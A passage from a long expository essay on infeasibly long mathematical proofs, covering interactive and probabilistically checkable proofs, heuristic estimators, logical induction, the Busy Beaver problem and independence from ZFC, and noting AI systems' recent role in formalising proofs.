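is 1 for every combination that makes the formula true and 0 for the others. The prover's claim is therefore that the eight values of g add up to 4. The protocol works because g also has a value when x, y and z are numbers other than 0 and 1.

1. The prover leaves x unknown, adds up g over the four combinations of y and z, and sends the result, 2x + 1. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 3, and confirms that they add up to 4.
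2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 10. Since 2 × 10 + 1 = 21, the prover must now show that g(10, y, z) adds up to 21 over the four combinations of y and z.
3. The prover leaves y unknown, adds up over z, and sends 9y<sup>2</sup> − 28y + 20. Its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 1, which add up to 21.
4. The checker picks y = 5, for which the expression gives 105.
5. The prover sends 140 − 175z. Its values at 0 and 1 are 140 and −35, which add up to 105.
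6. The checker picks z = 7, for which the expression gives −1,085. It then works out g(10, 5, 7) from the formula itself, gets (−35) × 31 = −1,085, and accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover had claimed five combinations. It could not have sent 2x + 1, because the values of that expression at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4. Any other expression of the form ax + b agrees with 2x + 1 for at most one value of x. If the checker picks x at random from a million numbers, the prover will almost certainly have to defend another false claim in the next round, and the checker will detect the falsehood through its own calculation at the end. The chance that the prover escapes detection over the three rounds is at most 4 in a million.

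A formula with 400 variables has 2<sup>400</sup> combinations, but the protocol needs only 400 rounds. Both sides keep the numbers small by working with remainders on division by a large prime. A prover can use the protocol to show that a formula is a tautology, meaning that no combination makes it false. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, a prover can therefore use a conversation to convince a checker of facts that have no short written proof.

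Soon afterwards Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. The result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems for which such conversations exist.

But the prover still has to do the long computation. With 400 variables, its first message is a sum over 2<sup>399</sup> combinations, and adding them up one by one would take more operations than Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe. Faster methods exist for many formulas, but nobody knows one that is fast for all of them. Interactive proofs could help a person check a superintelligence's claims, but they don't help a superintelligence that has no more powerful prover to consult.

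A record of the conversation is also poor evidence for anyone else, because a prover that knew the random numbers in advance could have faked it.

### Reading a few bits of a long proof

A single wrong line can invalidate a proof of a billion lines, and someone who reads a few lines at random will probably miss it. A probabilistically checkable proof is written in a format that spreads any mistake over much of the text. The format relies on the same fact as the protocol above, that two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere.

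In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved the PCP theorem, which implies that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits of such a proof, however long it is. Each check catches a false proof at least half the time, so the chance that 100 independent checks all miss it is less than 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. The checker's other work can also be small. For example, choosing a random place in a proof of 10<sup>130</sup> symbols takes only about 432 coin tosses.

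So a person with a laptop could check even a PA proof of Gödel's length sentence, if the proof existed in this format. But no machine could write it, since the format doesn't make a proof shorter. Like interactive proofs, the method reduces the work of checking a proof but doesn't reduce the work of producing it.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

A reasoner with nobody to ask can still test cases. By 2013 Tomás Oliveira e Silva had checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The reasoner can also make a heuristic argument, which treats quantities as random and unrelated unless there is some reason to think otherwise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

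1. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. Near 10,000 this is about one in nine.
2. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both are true for about one x in 85. The hundred numbers after 10,000 should therefore contain about 1.2 pairs.
3. The two are in fact slightly related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers the chance again. Together these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 1.6 pairs.

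There are four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091, which is more than expected but not surprising in such a small sample. The estimate is more accurate over longer ranges. Up to ten billion it gives about 27,411,000 pairs, and the true number is 27,412,679. The estimate grows without limit, so it predicts infinitely many twin primes.

Goldbach's conjecture looks even more likely to be true. By the same reasoning, an even number near 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> should be the sum of two primes in about 10<sup>15</sup> ways. The chance that it can't be written as such a sum is around e<sup>−10<sup>15</sup></sup>, and including all the larger even numbers hardly changes this.

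Nobody should be that confident, however. The first two steps of the twin-prime argument also give a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. As Christiano and his co-authors point out, the probability covers only the risk that the prediction fails by chance, not the risk that everyone has overlooked a connection.

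Heuristic arguments can give answers where a proof looks infeasible. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers the primes between e<sup>N</sup> and e<sup>N</sup> + 1000N, where N is a billion. About one in a billion numbers in this range is prime, so the interval should contain about 1,000 primes, and almost certainly between 500 and 2,000. Proving this might require testing individual numbers with more than 400 million digits. If N were 10<sup>130</sup>, the estimate would still be 1,000, though no machine could store one of these numbers in decimal form.

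### Two conjectures that the numbers supported

Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that the logarithmic integral li(x), which adds up the density 1/ln t from 0 to x, was very close to π(x) but slightly too large in every case he checked. Up to a million there are 78,498 primes, and li gives about 78,628. Gauss had checked up to three million, according to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014). *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* calls the numerical evidence by 1914 that li(x) is always larger "overwhelming".

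In 1914 John Littlewood proved that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often, but his proof did not show where. Stanley Skewes showed in 1933, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that it first happens below 10<sup>10<sup>10<sup>34</sup></sup></sup>. Later work lowered the bound to about 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>. *An asymptotic upper bound on prime gaps* (2015) reports that computers have found no crossing below 10<sup>14</sup>.

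More computation would not have helped much. The decisive term in Littlewood's theorem grows like ln ln ln x, which is 1.2 at 10<sup>14</sup> and only 1.9 at 10<sup>316</sup>, near the known crossing. The fastest known methods of counting the primes up to x take at least about √x steps, or 10<sup>158</sup> near that crossing. A direct check there would exceed Lloyd's limit of 10<sup>120</sup> operations, but Littlewood refuted the claim with an ordinary proof.

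The Mertens conjecture failed in a similar way. Each whole number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(x) is the total of the scores up to x. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that M(x) stays between −√x and √x for every x greater than 1, and *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that he relied on numerical evidence. That evidence still looks good, since |M(x)| is never more than 0.571√x for x from 2 to 10<sup>16</sup>, according to *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025).

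Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985. M(x)/√x is a sum of infinitely many waves, which usually cancel to a large extent. They found a place where enough of the biggest waves peak together to push the total above 1. Nobody has calculated M(x) for a counterexample. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (Kim and Nguyen, 2025) proves that there is one below e<sup>1.96 × 10<sup>19</sup></sup>, a number with more than 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> digits.

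Kim and Nguyen's bound also counts against a 2004 extrapolation by Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune, who used computed values of M(x) to predict that the first counterexample would be near e<sup>5.15 × 10<sup>23</sup></sup>. The exponent in the bound is about 26,000 times smaller.

A heuristic argument would have done better than the computed values on the main question. If the nonzero scores were random, like coin tosses, M(x) would go beyond √x again and again, so the Mertens conjecture would be false. But M(x) would also be outside the limits about one time in five, and up to 10<sup>16</sup> it never is. The model gives the right answer about the conjecture even though the scores clearly don't behave like coin tosses.

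Computers have checked more than ten trillion of the infinitely many cases the Riemann hypothesis covers and found no exception. But these checks are weak evidence for the hypothesis unless there is some reason to expect a counterexample to be small.

### Prices for unproved statements

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The 87,653rd digit of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

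*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a machine can meet. It describes an imaginary market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price acts as a probability. Each day a theorem prover publishes more theorems. Each trader is a program that takes at most some fixed power of n steps to choose its trades on day n.

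A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. An outcome counts as possible on a given day if the theorems published by then don't rule it out. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits it.

The criterion implies that every price converges, to one dollar for a theorem and to zero for a statement that the axioms refute. The price of an independent statement converges to a value strictly in between. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that simply paid out on proofs would not do this, because its prices would give only the probability that a proof exists.

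The most relevant consequence concerns theorems that are easy to list but hard to prove, such as the earlier statements "P never halts on input k". In a market that satisfies the criterion, the price of the kth statement on day k approaches one dollar as k increases, even though the theorem prover may not reach the proof until vastly later. If the price kept falling below, say, 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect the profit.

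Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it adds more traders, gives each a limited budget and combines them into one. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and give no definite figure, since it depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists traders. They also prove that no computable function gives the time by which the price of a given theorem will be close to one dollar. As with proof length, such a function would let a machine decide which statements are theorems, which no machine can do.

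The logical induction criterion also guarantees nothing about the price of Goldbach's conjecture on any day that a physical machine could reach, because it depends only on what happens in the long run. If someone changed all the prices on the first 10<sup>120</sup> days, the market would still satisfy it. Logical induction gives a precise account of reasonable belief without proof, but it doesn't determine what a superintelligence should believe about a particular statement.

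### Programs that weigh heuristic arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu, writing at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, want a program that can judge arguments like the one about twin primes. A proof checker either accepts a proof or leaves the question open. Their program, called a heuristic estimator, would instead take a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and return a best guess that further arguments could change.

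They list six properties that such a program should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, it should respect proofs, and it should treat two quantities as unrelated if no argument connects them. In 2022 they knew of no program with all six.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no other information, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate starts at 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and once all twenty digits are known it reaches the true value, 78. If the estimator could have predicted this drop, it should have started lower. But they show that for one estimation problem, about products of related random quantities, a natural version of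 this requirement is at least as hard to meet as counting the combinations of true and false values that make a logical formula true.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason into a precise conjecture. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e<sup>−1,000</sup>.

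Some circuits with a special structure do have this property, such as one that flips every bit. The conjecture is that a fast program could recognise every circuit with the property from a short hint about its structure, but would reject 99% of random circuits whatever hint it was given. If 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false. The post suggests that the weaker version is true but probably independent of ZFC, since it may be impossible to prove that no circuit has the property by pure luck.

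Progress since then has been mainly on random cases. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a method that estimates the average output of a random neural network more efficiently than running it on sample inputs. The group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of a system with structure, a category that includes most of mathematics.

### Whether high confidence is enough

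In comments on *Incompleteness ex machina*, a 2018 post on his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he was 99.99999% confident that e + π is irrational, meaning that it cannot be written as a fraction of two whole numbers. He added that a proof would hardly make him more confident, because it might contain an undiscovered error. He saw no reason why the sum should be rational, and at most one of e + π, e + 2π, e + 3π and so on can be rational.

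The mathematician Joshua Zelinsky replied that his own confidence was only about 99%. Aaronson then lowered his to 99.99%, reasoning that he would probably be wrong about at least one of 10,000 questions that seemed equally obvious. His doubt had grown a thousandfold during a short online exchange, which suggests that the original figure had little basis. By contrast, the error rate of an interactive proof depends on the checker's random choices, and one can prove that it is small.

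Doron Zeilberger argued in 1993 that mathematicians would come to accept results that were highly probable but not proved. He imagined a future article stating that Goldbach's conjecture was more than 99.999% certain and that a complete proof would cost $10 billion. In the same year Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn warned against treating unproved results as established. They cited the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which in their view collapsed in the early twentieth century after a generation of brilliant speculation.

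The case for insisting on proof is that mathematicians build on each other's results, so small chances of error accumulate. If an argument uses 10,000 unproved statements, each with an independent 99.99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. At 99.99999% each, it is 99.9%, so it matters a great deal whether the higher confidence is justified. A single false assumption can also make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction.

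Aaronson pointed out that published proofs contain errors too, but proof checkers like Lean have made this a weaker reason to do without proof. High confidence is often enough for a single practical decision. For example, people trust their money to encryption that relies on factoring being hard, which no one has proved. In mathematics, it is safer to state an unproved assumption openly, as Mangerel did with the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

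Some questions can't be answered with high confidence either way. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask whether any 256-bit input gives an output of 256 zeros. There are 2<sup>256</sup> inputs, and each has a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance if the outputs behave randomly, so the probability that at least one works is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Trying them all would take about 10<sup>77</sup> attempts. If each attempt erased at least one bit, a room-temperature computer couldn't make that many even with the Sun's entire output. Unless someone finds a weakness in the function or gets lucky early in the search, the best available estimate is 63%.

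## Whether questions people ask have infeasible proofs

Nearly all the statements known to have only enormous proofs are ones that logicians constructed to have that property. Friedman's statement about trees looks more natural, but it needs an enormous proof only in PA. The theorems on proof length would still be true if every question that people ask for other reasons could be settled by a proof of a few hundred pages. Judging whether infeasible proofs matter outside logic therefore requires evidence about particular questions and about how mathematicians choose them.

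### Statements that may be true by luck

In 2005 the website Edge asked scientists what they believed but could not prove. The physicist Freeman Dyson answered that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. For example, 2<sup>19</sup> is 524,288, which reversed is 882,425, and that is not a power of 5.

His reason was a probability estimate. On average, about 3.3 powers of 2 and 1.4 powers of 5 have any given number of digits, so there are about five pairs to compare at each length. If the digits behave randomly, a given pair of ten-digit numbers has about a one in ten billion chance of matching, and each extra digit makes a match ten times less likely. The chance of any match among the powers of 2 above a billion is therefore less than one in a billion, and the smaller powers are easy to check.

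Dyson also claimed that his statement has no proof, because a proof would have to use some pattern in the digits and he assumed that they have none. But the digits do have some patterns. For example, every power of 5 from 125 onwards ends in 125 or 625, so a power of 2 whose digits reverse to give one of these would have to begin with 521 or 526. This is far from a proof, but Dyson gave no reason why a cleverer use of such patterns must fail.

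If Dyson is right, his statement is independent of the standard axioms, so it has no proof of any length. A version that limits the size of the numbers may have a proof, but an infeasible one. One example is the claim that no power of 2 with at most 10<sup>1000</sup> digits reverses to a power of 5. If this is true, PA has a proof that checks every case. Patterns in the last few digits rule out many cases at once, but would still leave far more cases than the 10<sup>120</sup> operations in Lloyd's estimate for the universe. If the claim is true only by luck, there is presumably no shorter proof.

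The mathematician John Conway made a similar argument in 2013 about problems like the Collatz conjecture. One of his examples has three rules: 2k becomes 3k, 4k + 1 becomes 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 becomes 3k − 1. Starting from 4, the sequence goes 6, 9, 7, 5 and back to 4. Starting from 8, it goes 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51 and so on, apparently without returning to 8. Each even number grows by half and each odd number shrinks by about a quarter, so if the two are equally common, the numbers grow by about 6% per step. The larger they get, the less likely the sequence is to return to its starting point. Conway called conclusions of this kind "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious".

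John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can answer every question about sequences that generalize the Collatz problem, so some of these questions are independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. In 2013 he suggested that very simple ones are probably independent too, and that nobody will be able to prove their independence. The 1972 theorem only weakly supports this, because its hard cases have long lists of rules that encode a computer program.

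### Short strings that take many steps to reach

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram made the much broader claim that almost every area of mathematics has short theorems with only long proofs. He compared proving theorems to rewriting strings of symbols by fixed rules. The axioms are the starting strings, each rewriting is a step in a proof, and every string reached is a theorem. If the rules always make strings longer, a short string has to appear early or not at all, but if they can also make strings shorter, the only path to a short string may go through very long ones. Wolfram often found short strings that took many steps to reach.

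He suspects that many such systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they produce than running them. One can always add a rule that produces a particular string immediately, just as one can add an axiom, but he thinks no general shortcut exists.

Wolfram's claim is a conjecture based on experiments with simple systems. His examples from ordinary mathematics, Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem, have long proofs, but people and computers have written them out. He also suspects that mathematicians would rarely find the theorems he has in mind interesting, because they would look like isolated facts. If so, his claim is compatible with the belief Spencer discussed in 1983, that short interesting theorems have short proofs.

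### Finite questions with too many cases

Mathematicians ask some questions that have only finitely many cases, but far too many to check. One is how many guests a party needs to guarantee that five all know each other or five are all strangers. By 2024 mathematicians had narrowed the answer to between 43 and 46. With 43 guests there are 903 pairs, and each pair either know each other or don't, so there are 2<sup>903</sup> possible parties, or about 7 × 10<sup>271</sup>. Treating parties that differ only in the guests' names as the same still leaves about 10<sup>219</sup>.

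PA can settle the question for 43 guests with a proof that goes through every case. That proof is infeasible, but there may be a much shorter one. In 1995 Brendan McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski showed that 25 guests always include four who all know each other or five who are all strangers, even though there are 2<sup>300</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>) possible parties of that size. They used computers to check whether any smaller parties could fit together into a counterexample, and found that none could. So a huge number of cases is not good evidence that the shortest proof is huge.

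### The Busy Beaver function

Dyson, Conway and Wolfram chose their own examples. A fairer test would include every question up to a certain length, whether or not anyone finds it interesting. The Busy Beaver function comes close to such a test.

The busy beaver problem concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers that move along an endless tape of cells. At each step the machine reads the symbol in its current cell, then looks up in a table what to write there, whether to move left or right, and which of its n states to enter next. The table can also make it halt. In the standard version the only symbols are 0 and 1, and every cell starts as 0. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) defines BB(n) as the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, excluding machines that never halt. Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962 as a contest.

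Finding BB(n) requires settling whether each n-state machine halts, or at least showing that it can't halt later than the record. "This machine halts" is an existential statement, because some number of steps confirms it, and "this machine never halts" is a universal one. The busy beaver contest therefore produces a complete list of the simplest questions of both forms.

The first three values of the Busy Beaver function are 1, 6 and 21. Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* dates the fourth, 107, to work by Allen Brady in 1983. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Anyone could confirm this by running the machine, but it took another 35 years to prove that no five-state machine halts after more steps.

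The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration of mostly amateurs, produced the proof in 2024. There are about 17 trillion five-state tables, but many differ only in the names of the states or in instructions the machine never uses. According to the abstract quoted in Feedbagel's *Researchers Formally Verify Fifth Busy Beaver Value S(5) = 47,176,870 Using Coq*, the proof decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. It is written for Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq.

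Programs settled nearly all of these machines. To show that a machine never halts, a program can look for a set of tape patterns that includes the starting tape, that the machine never leaves, and that contains no pattern on which it halts. A few machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, starts repeating itself only after about 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. No computer could follow it that far one step at a time, so contributors proved rules that skip enormous numbers of steps.

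*TMBR* (2026), a monthly digest from the collaboration's BusyBeaverWiki, reports that volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean on 25 July 2026. One of them had used Claude to translate all of it except the parts on Skelet #1 and one other machine. Every question on the five-state list therefore has a feasible proof.

### Six states and Antihydra

The running times are far larger with six states. In June 2025 an anonymous contributor called mxdys set a new lower bound on BB(6) and surpassed it nine days later, Quanta Magazine (2025) reports. The current bound can be described using three towers of tens, in which each ten is the exponent of the one below. The first tower is about eight tens high. Its value is the height of the second tower, and the second tower's value is the height of the third. BB(6) is larger than the value of the third tower.

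The statement that this record-holding machine halts is true and existential. The obvious proof, a record of its run, is as infeasible as any proof that logicians have constructed, but mxdys has a feasible one. Proofs for machines like this describe how a stage of the run changes the length of a block of symbols, then reason about the lengths without writing them out. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that for the machine that held the record from 2022 until June 2025, one needs only the remainders of some gigantic numbers on division by 3. Such remainders can be easy to find. For example, the remainder of 2<sup>n</sup> depends only on whether n is even.

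Other six-state machines have resisted every shortcut. The best known is Antihydra, which mxdys reported in June 2024. Its behaviour amounts to a simple calculation with a number h and a counter c:

1. Start with h = 8 and c = 0.
2. If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1 from c.
3. If c is −1, halt.
4. Otherwise add half of h to h, rounding the half down, and go back to step 2.

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90. Antihydra halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd values so far as even ones. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, people have followed the calculation for 2<sup>38</sup> rounds, about 275 billion, and by that point c is above 137 billion.

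If even and odd numbers were equally likely, c would go up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability. Let P(n) be the chance that c ever reaches −1 from n. Then P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2), and the solution that shrinks to zero as n grows is P(n) = r<sup>n+1</sup>, where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The chance from the counter's present value is less than 1 in 10<sup>28,000,000,000</sup>. It is hard to think of an unproved statement with a smaller estimated chance of being false, though the estimate again ignores any unknown pattern.

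To prove that Antihydra never halts, it would be enough to show that at least a third of the values of h up to any point are even, but nobody knows how to do this. Whether h is even or odd depends on which half of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the fractional part of ξ(3/2)<sup>n</sup>, for a certain constant ξ. In 1968 Kurt Mahler asked whether these fractional parts all stay in the lower half for some positive ξ, which is still unknown. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, says that determining whether Antihydra halts seems beyond any known mathematical technique.

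Antihydra's table takes only about 56 bits to specify, so even very short questions can look as unprovable as Dyson's. Antihydra also suggests that such questions can be natural, because the contest produced it without anyone choosing it, and it is closely related to a problem a mathematician had posed more than fifty years earlier.

The wiki calls machines of this kind Cryptids, and some of them probably halt. They are the best candidates for infeasible proofs in this field. If a Cryptid halts, its run is a PA proof that it halts, so the question is not independent of PA. But the run could be far longer than the physical budget allows, and if the machine halts only by chance, there may be no shorter proof. Nobody has shown that any Cryptid lacks a short proof.

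*ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that runs a machine, looks for repeated structures, uses the language model Gemini to guess a rule, and proves the rule in Lean. The system found previously undocumented rules for 11 six-state machines. The rules resemble the Collatz process and make the halting questions much clearer, but whether the 11 machines halt is still unknown.

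### The smallest machine that defeats ZFC

For some n, ZFC certainly cannot determine BB(n). One can build a machine that checks every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this, so it cannot determine BB(n) when n is the machine's number of states. The same is true of ZFC, because the axiom of choice makes no difference here.

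In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson published the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was 432. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four more records in October 2026, with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. The discoverers of the 254- and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and Vladimir Reshetnikov formalised the 215-state one with Claude. In November, according to theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, someone used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. This does not lower the record for ZFC.

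The proof of BB(5) uses nothing beyond ZF, so the smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20. After the new bounds on BB(6), he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he had no idea of the true number but should lower his guess.

A small change to the construction behind these independence results gives a statement that is provable, but only by infeasibly long proofs. Let N be the running time of the six-state record holder, and suppose the machine looks only for contradictions with at most N symbols and loops forever if it finds none. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, and ZF can prove this by following the search to the end. Any such proof can be turned into a proof of the finite consistency statement for N with little added length, so by Pudlák's bound the original proof needs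 at least about N<sup>ε</sup> symbols. N is so large that this is infeasible even if ε is a billionth. A few hundred states are probably enough for the whole machine. But it is as artificial as Gödel's sentence, and nobody knows whether a simpler machine with a more natural task would also give infeasible proofs.

Machines for well-known conjectures are smaller. Members of the Lean community (2024) discussed a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a September preprint by Joseph Shunia gives a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. That machine's table fits in 300 bytes, and if it works as claimed, the 17 million lines of Lean prove that it never halts. They are the longest proof so far for a question this famous and this short, but nobody knows how much shorter a proof could be.

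Physics has questions with cutoffs of the same enormous size. Shiraishi shows that the size of the grid that must be tested for frustration-freeness grows at least as fast as the Busy Beaver function as the number of basic states per particle increases. If a Turing machine needs k cells of tape before it halts, there are energy rules that pass the test on every square grid with sides shorter than k and fail on large enough ones. Frustration-freeness matters to physicists, but the rules in the proof encode a computer, and a physicist studying a real material may never encounter anything like them.

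### Why finding proofs is feasible at all

In a 2022 essay, Gowers asked how mathematicians ever find proofs if proof search is so hard in general. He concluded that the statements they prove must be special in some way, and started a project to find out how.

He was especially interested in what he calls motivated proofs, in which each step is a natural response to the state of the problem. Such a proof can be long and still be easy to find, because the searcher has few sensible options at each point. A number's secret pair of prime factors, by contrast, gives a short proof that is hard to find because there are no clues to it. If the questions people ask mostly have motivated proofs, the general theorems about proof search have little bearing on them. But that is a hypothesis about mathematics as people practise it, and nobody has defined motivated proofs precisely enough to test it.

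In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) describe the same idea using a network with a point for every provable statement and a link for every deduction. Human mathematics is a small part of this network, which grows very quickly. Suppose we start with ten statements and, at each stage, join every pair from the previous stage with "and". After seven stages there are roughly 10<sup>128</sup> statements, and hardly any of them are worth reading.

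In their account, abstraction, which includes the use of lemmas and definitions, keeps human mathematics manageable. It makes proofs shorter, but each new theorem or definition also gives the searcher one more option at every step. A bad choice of abstractions could therefore make proofs harder to find.

Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether some property of the network could distinguish the part that people study. They don't claim that one exists, and they compare the history of mathematics to evolution, where accidents play a large role. If much of what people study is the result of accident, we have less reason to think that future questions will be as tractable as past ones. A superintelligence would also choose its own abstractions, and might end up in parts of the network where short proofs are rare.

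Jutla and Sharma look for the explanation in the physical world. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli relied on audible overtones to propose that any shape of a vibrating string is a sum of simple waves. Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange rejected the idea because they thought it could not work for a string plucked into a triangle. Jutla and Sharma think that physical processes have in effect already done the hard search, and that mathematicians observe the results.

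They also offer set theory as a negative case. They say it cut itself off from physics, which led to paradoxes and then to theorems that hardly anyone outside the field uses. This seems unfair, since the short proof of Boolos's inference works only because it can refer to sets. Nature can also be a source of hard questions, as Shiraishi's grids show. So borrowing from nature may explain how people found many good ideas, but it doesn't show that the questions they ask have feasible proofs.

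### The selection effect

The long record of solved problems is weak evidence that mathematical questions usually have feasible proofs, because only problems with feasible proofs get solved. If half of all interesting questions had only infeasible proofs, textbooks would look much as they do now.

Mathematicians also choose what to work on. They tend to drop questions on which nobody makes progress, and to lose interest in questions like Dyson's that seem to have no underlying reason. This makes infeasible proofs look rarer than they are. But there is also a bias in the other direction. A problem that stays open for a century becomes famous, so lists of great unsolved problems contain more than their share of hard questions. Even some of these have now been solved, including the Riemann hypothesis.

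We can learn more by fixing a list of questions in advance and counting how many remain unsettled as solvers improve. The count should keep falling towards zero if all the questions have feasible proofs, and level off above zero if some don't. The six-state machines are such a list. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for February gives 1,314 unsettled machines at the start of the month and 1,214 at the end. There were 797 left on 30 September and 608 on 30 October. These figures count equivalent machines once, and treat a machine as settled only when a proof checker has accepted the result. The wiki attributes much of the recent progress to AI.

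So far there is no sign of levelling off, and most machines that looked hard in February just needed more work. One had seemed to require the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, a deep result about logarithms, until contributors found a way to formalise the proof without it. But the few dozen known Cryptids are still on the list. If stronger AI systems settled all the other machines but made no progress on the Cryptids for years, that would be better evidence for Conway's view than the probability arguments, though still not a proof.

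A complete answer for six-state machines would show how soon infeasible proofs appear when nobody is choosing the questions. It would not show how common such proofs are among the questions people care about, because most mathematicians never ask whether an arbitrary machine halts.

### Proving that a famous problem has no feasible proof

Nobody appears to have shown that any famous open problem needs an infeasibly long proof in ZFC. Pudlák described such a result as a distant goal in 1998, and it still seems beyond known methods.

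Logicians usually show that a statement is independent by constructing a mathematical world in which the axioms are true and the statement is false. This is impossible for a statement with an infeasible proof, because a provable statement is true in every world where the axioms are true. Showing that the statement has no short proof would require a world in which the axioms appear true to anyone who reads only short proofs. Pakhomov and Daoud built something like this for their weak axioms about remainders. Nobody knows how to do it for a natural statement and axioms as strong as ZFC.

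Friedman's method needs a statement whose smallest example is enormous, and Gödel's needs a statement about proofs. Goldbach's conjecture is neither, since it is not about proofs and does not say that some huge number exists. Even for ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic, which are far weaker than ZFC, logicians had not proved by 2025 that any tautologies need proofs longer than every fixed power of the tautologies' length.

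Such a result would also need an assumption that ZFC cannot feasibly prove. If a contradiction had a short proof in ZFC, every statement would have one too. So anyone who shows that Goldbach's conjecture has no ZFC proof of fewer than N symbols also shows that ZFC cannot prove a contradiction in much fewer than N symbols. By Pudlák's bound, a ZFC proof of this second claim needs at least about N<sup>ε</sup> symbols, which is infeasible for large enough N. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by assuming that ZFC is consistent, and few would object.

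To show that Goldbach's conjecture has only infeasible proofs, one must show that it has a proof. But if ZFC is consistent, it proves no false universal statement, so this would settle the question for anyone who accepts that ZFC is consistent. Someone could show that every ZFC proof of the answer is infeasible and still leave the answer unknown only where a proof or refutation is guaranteed in advance, as with the party of 43 guests.

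## The prediction that machines would not settle major questions, and the record so far

Since the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have used theorems about long proofs to argue that computers would do little to solve major open problems in mathematics. AI systems have now worked on several of those problems, so we can compare the argument with the results.

### Rabin's 1974 address

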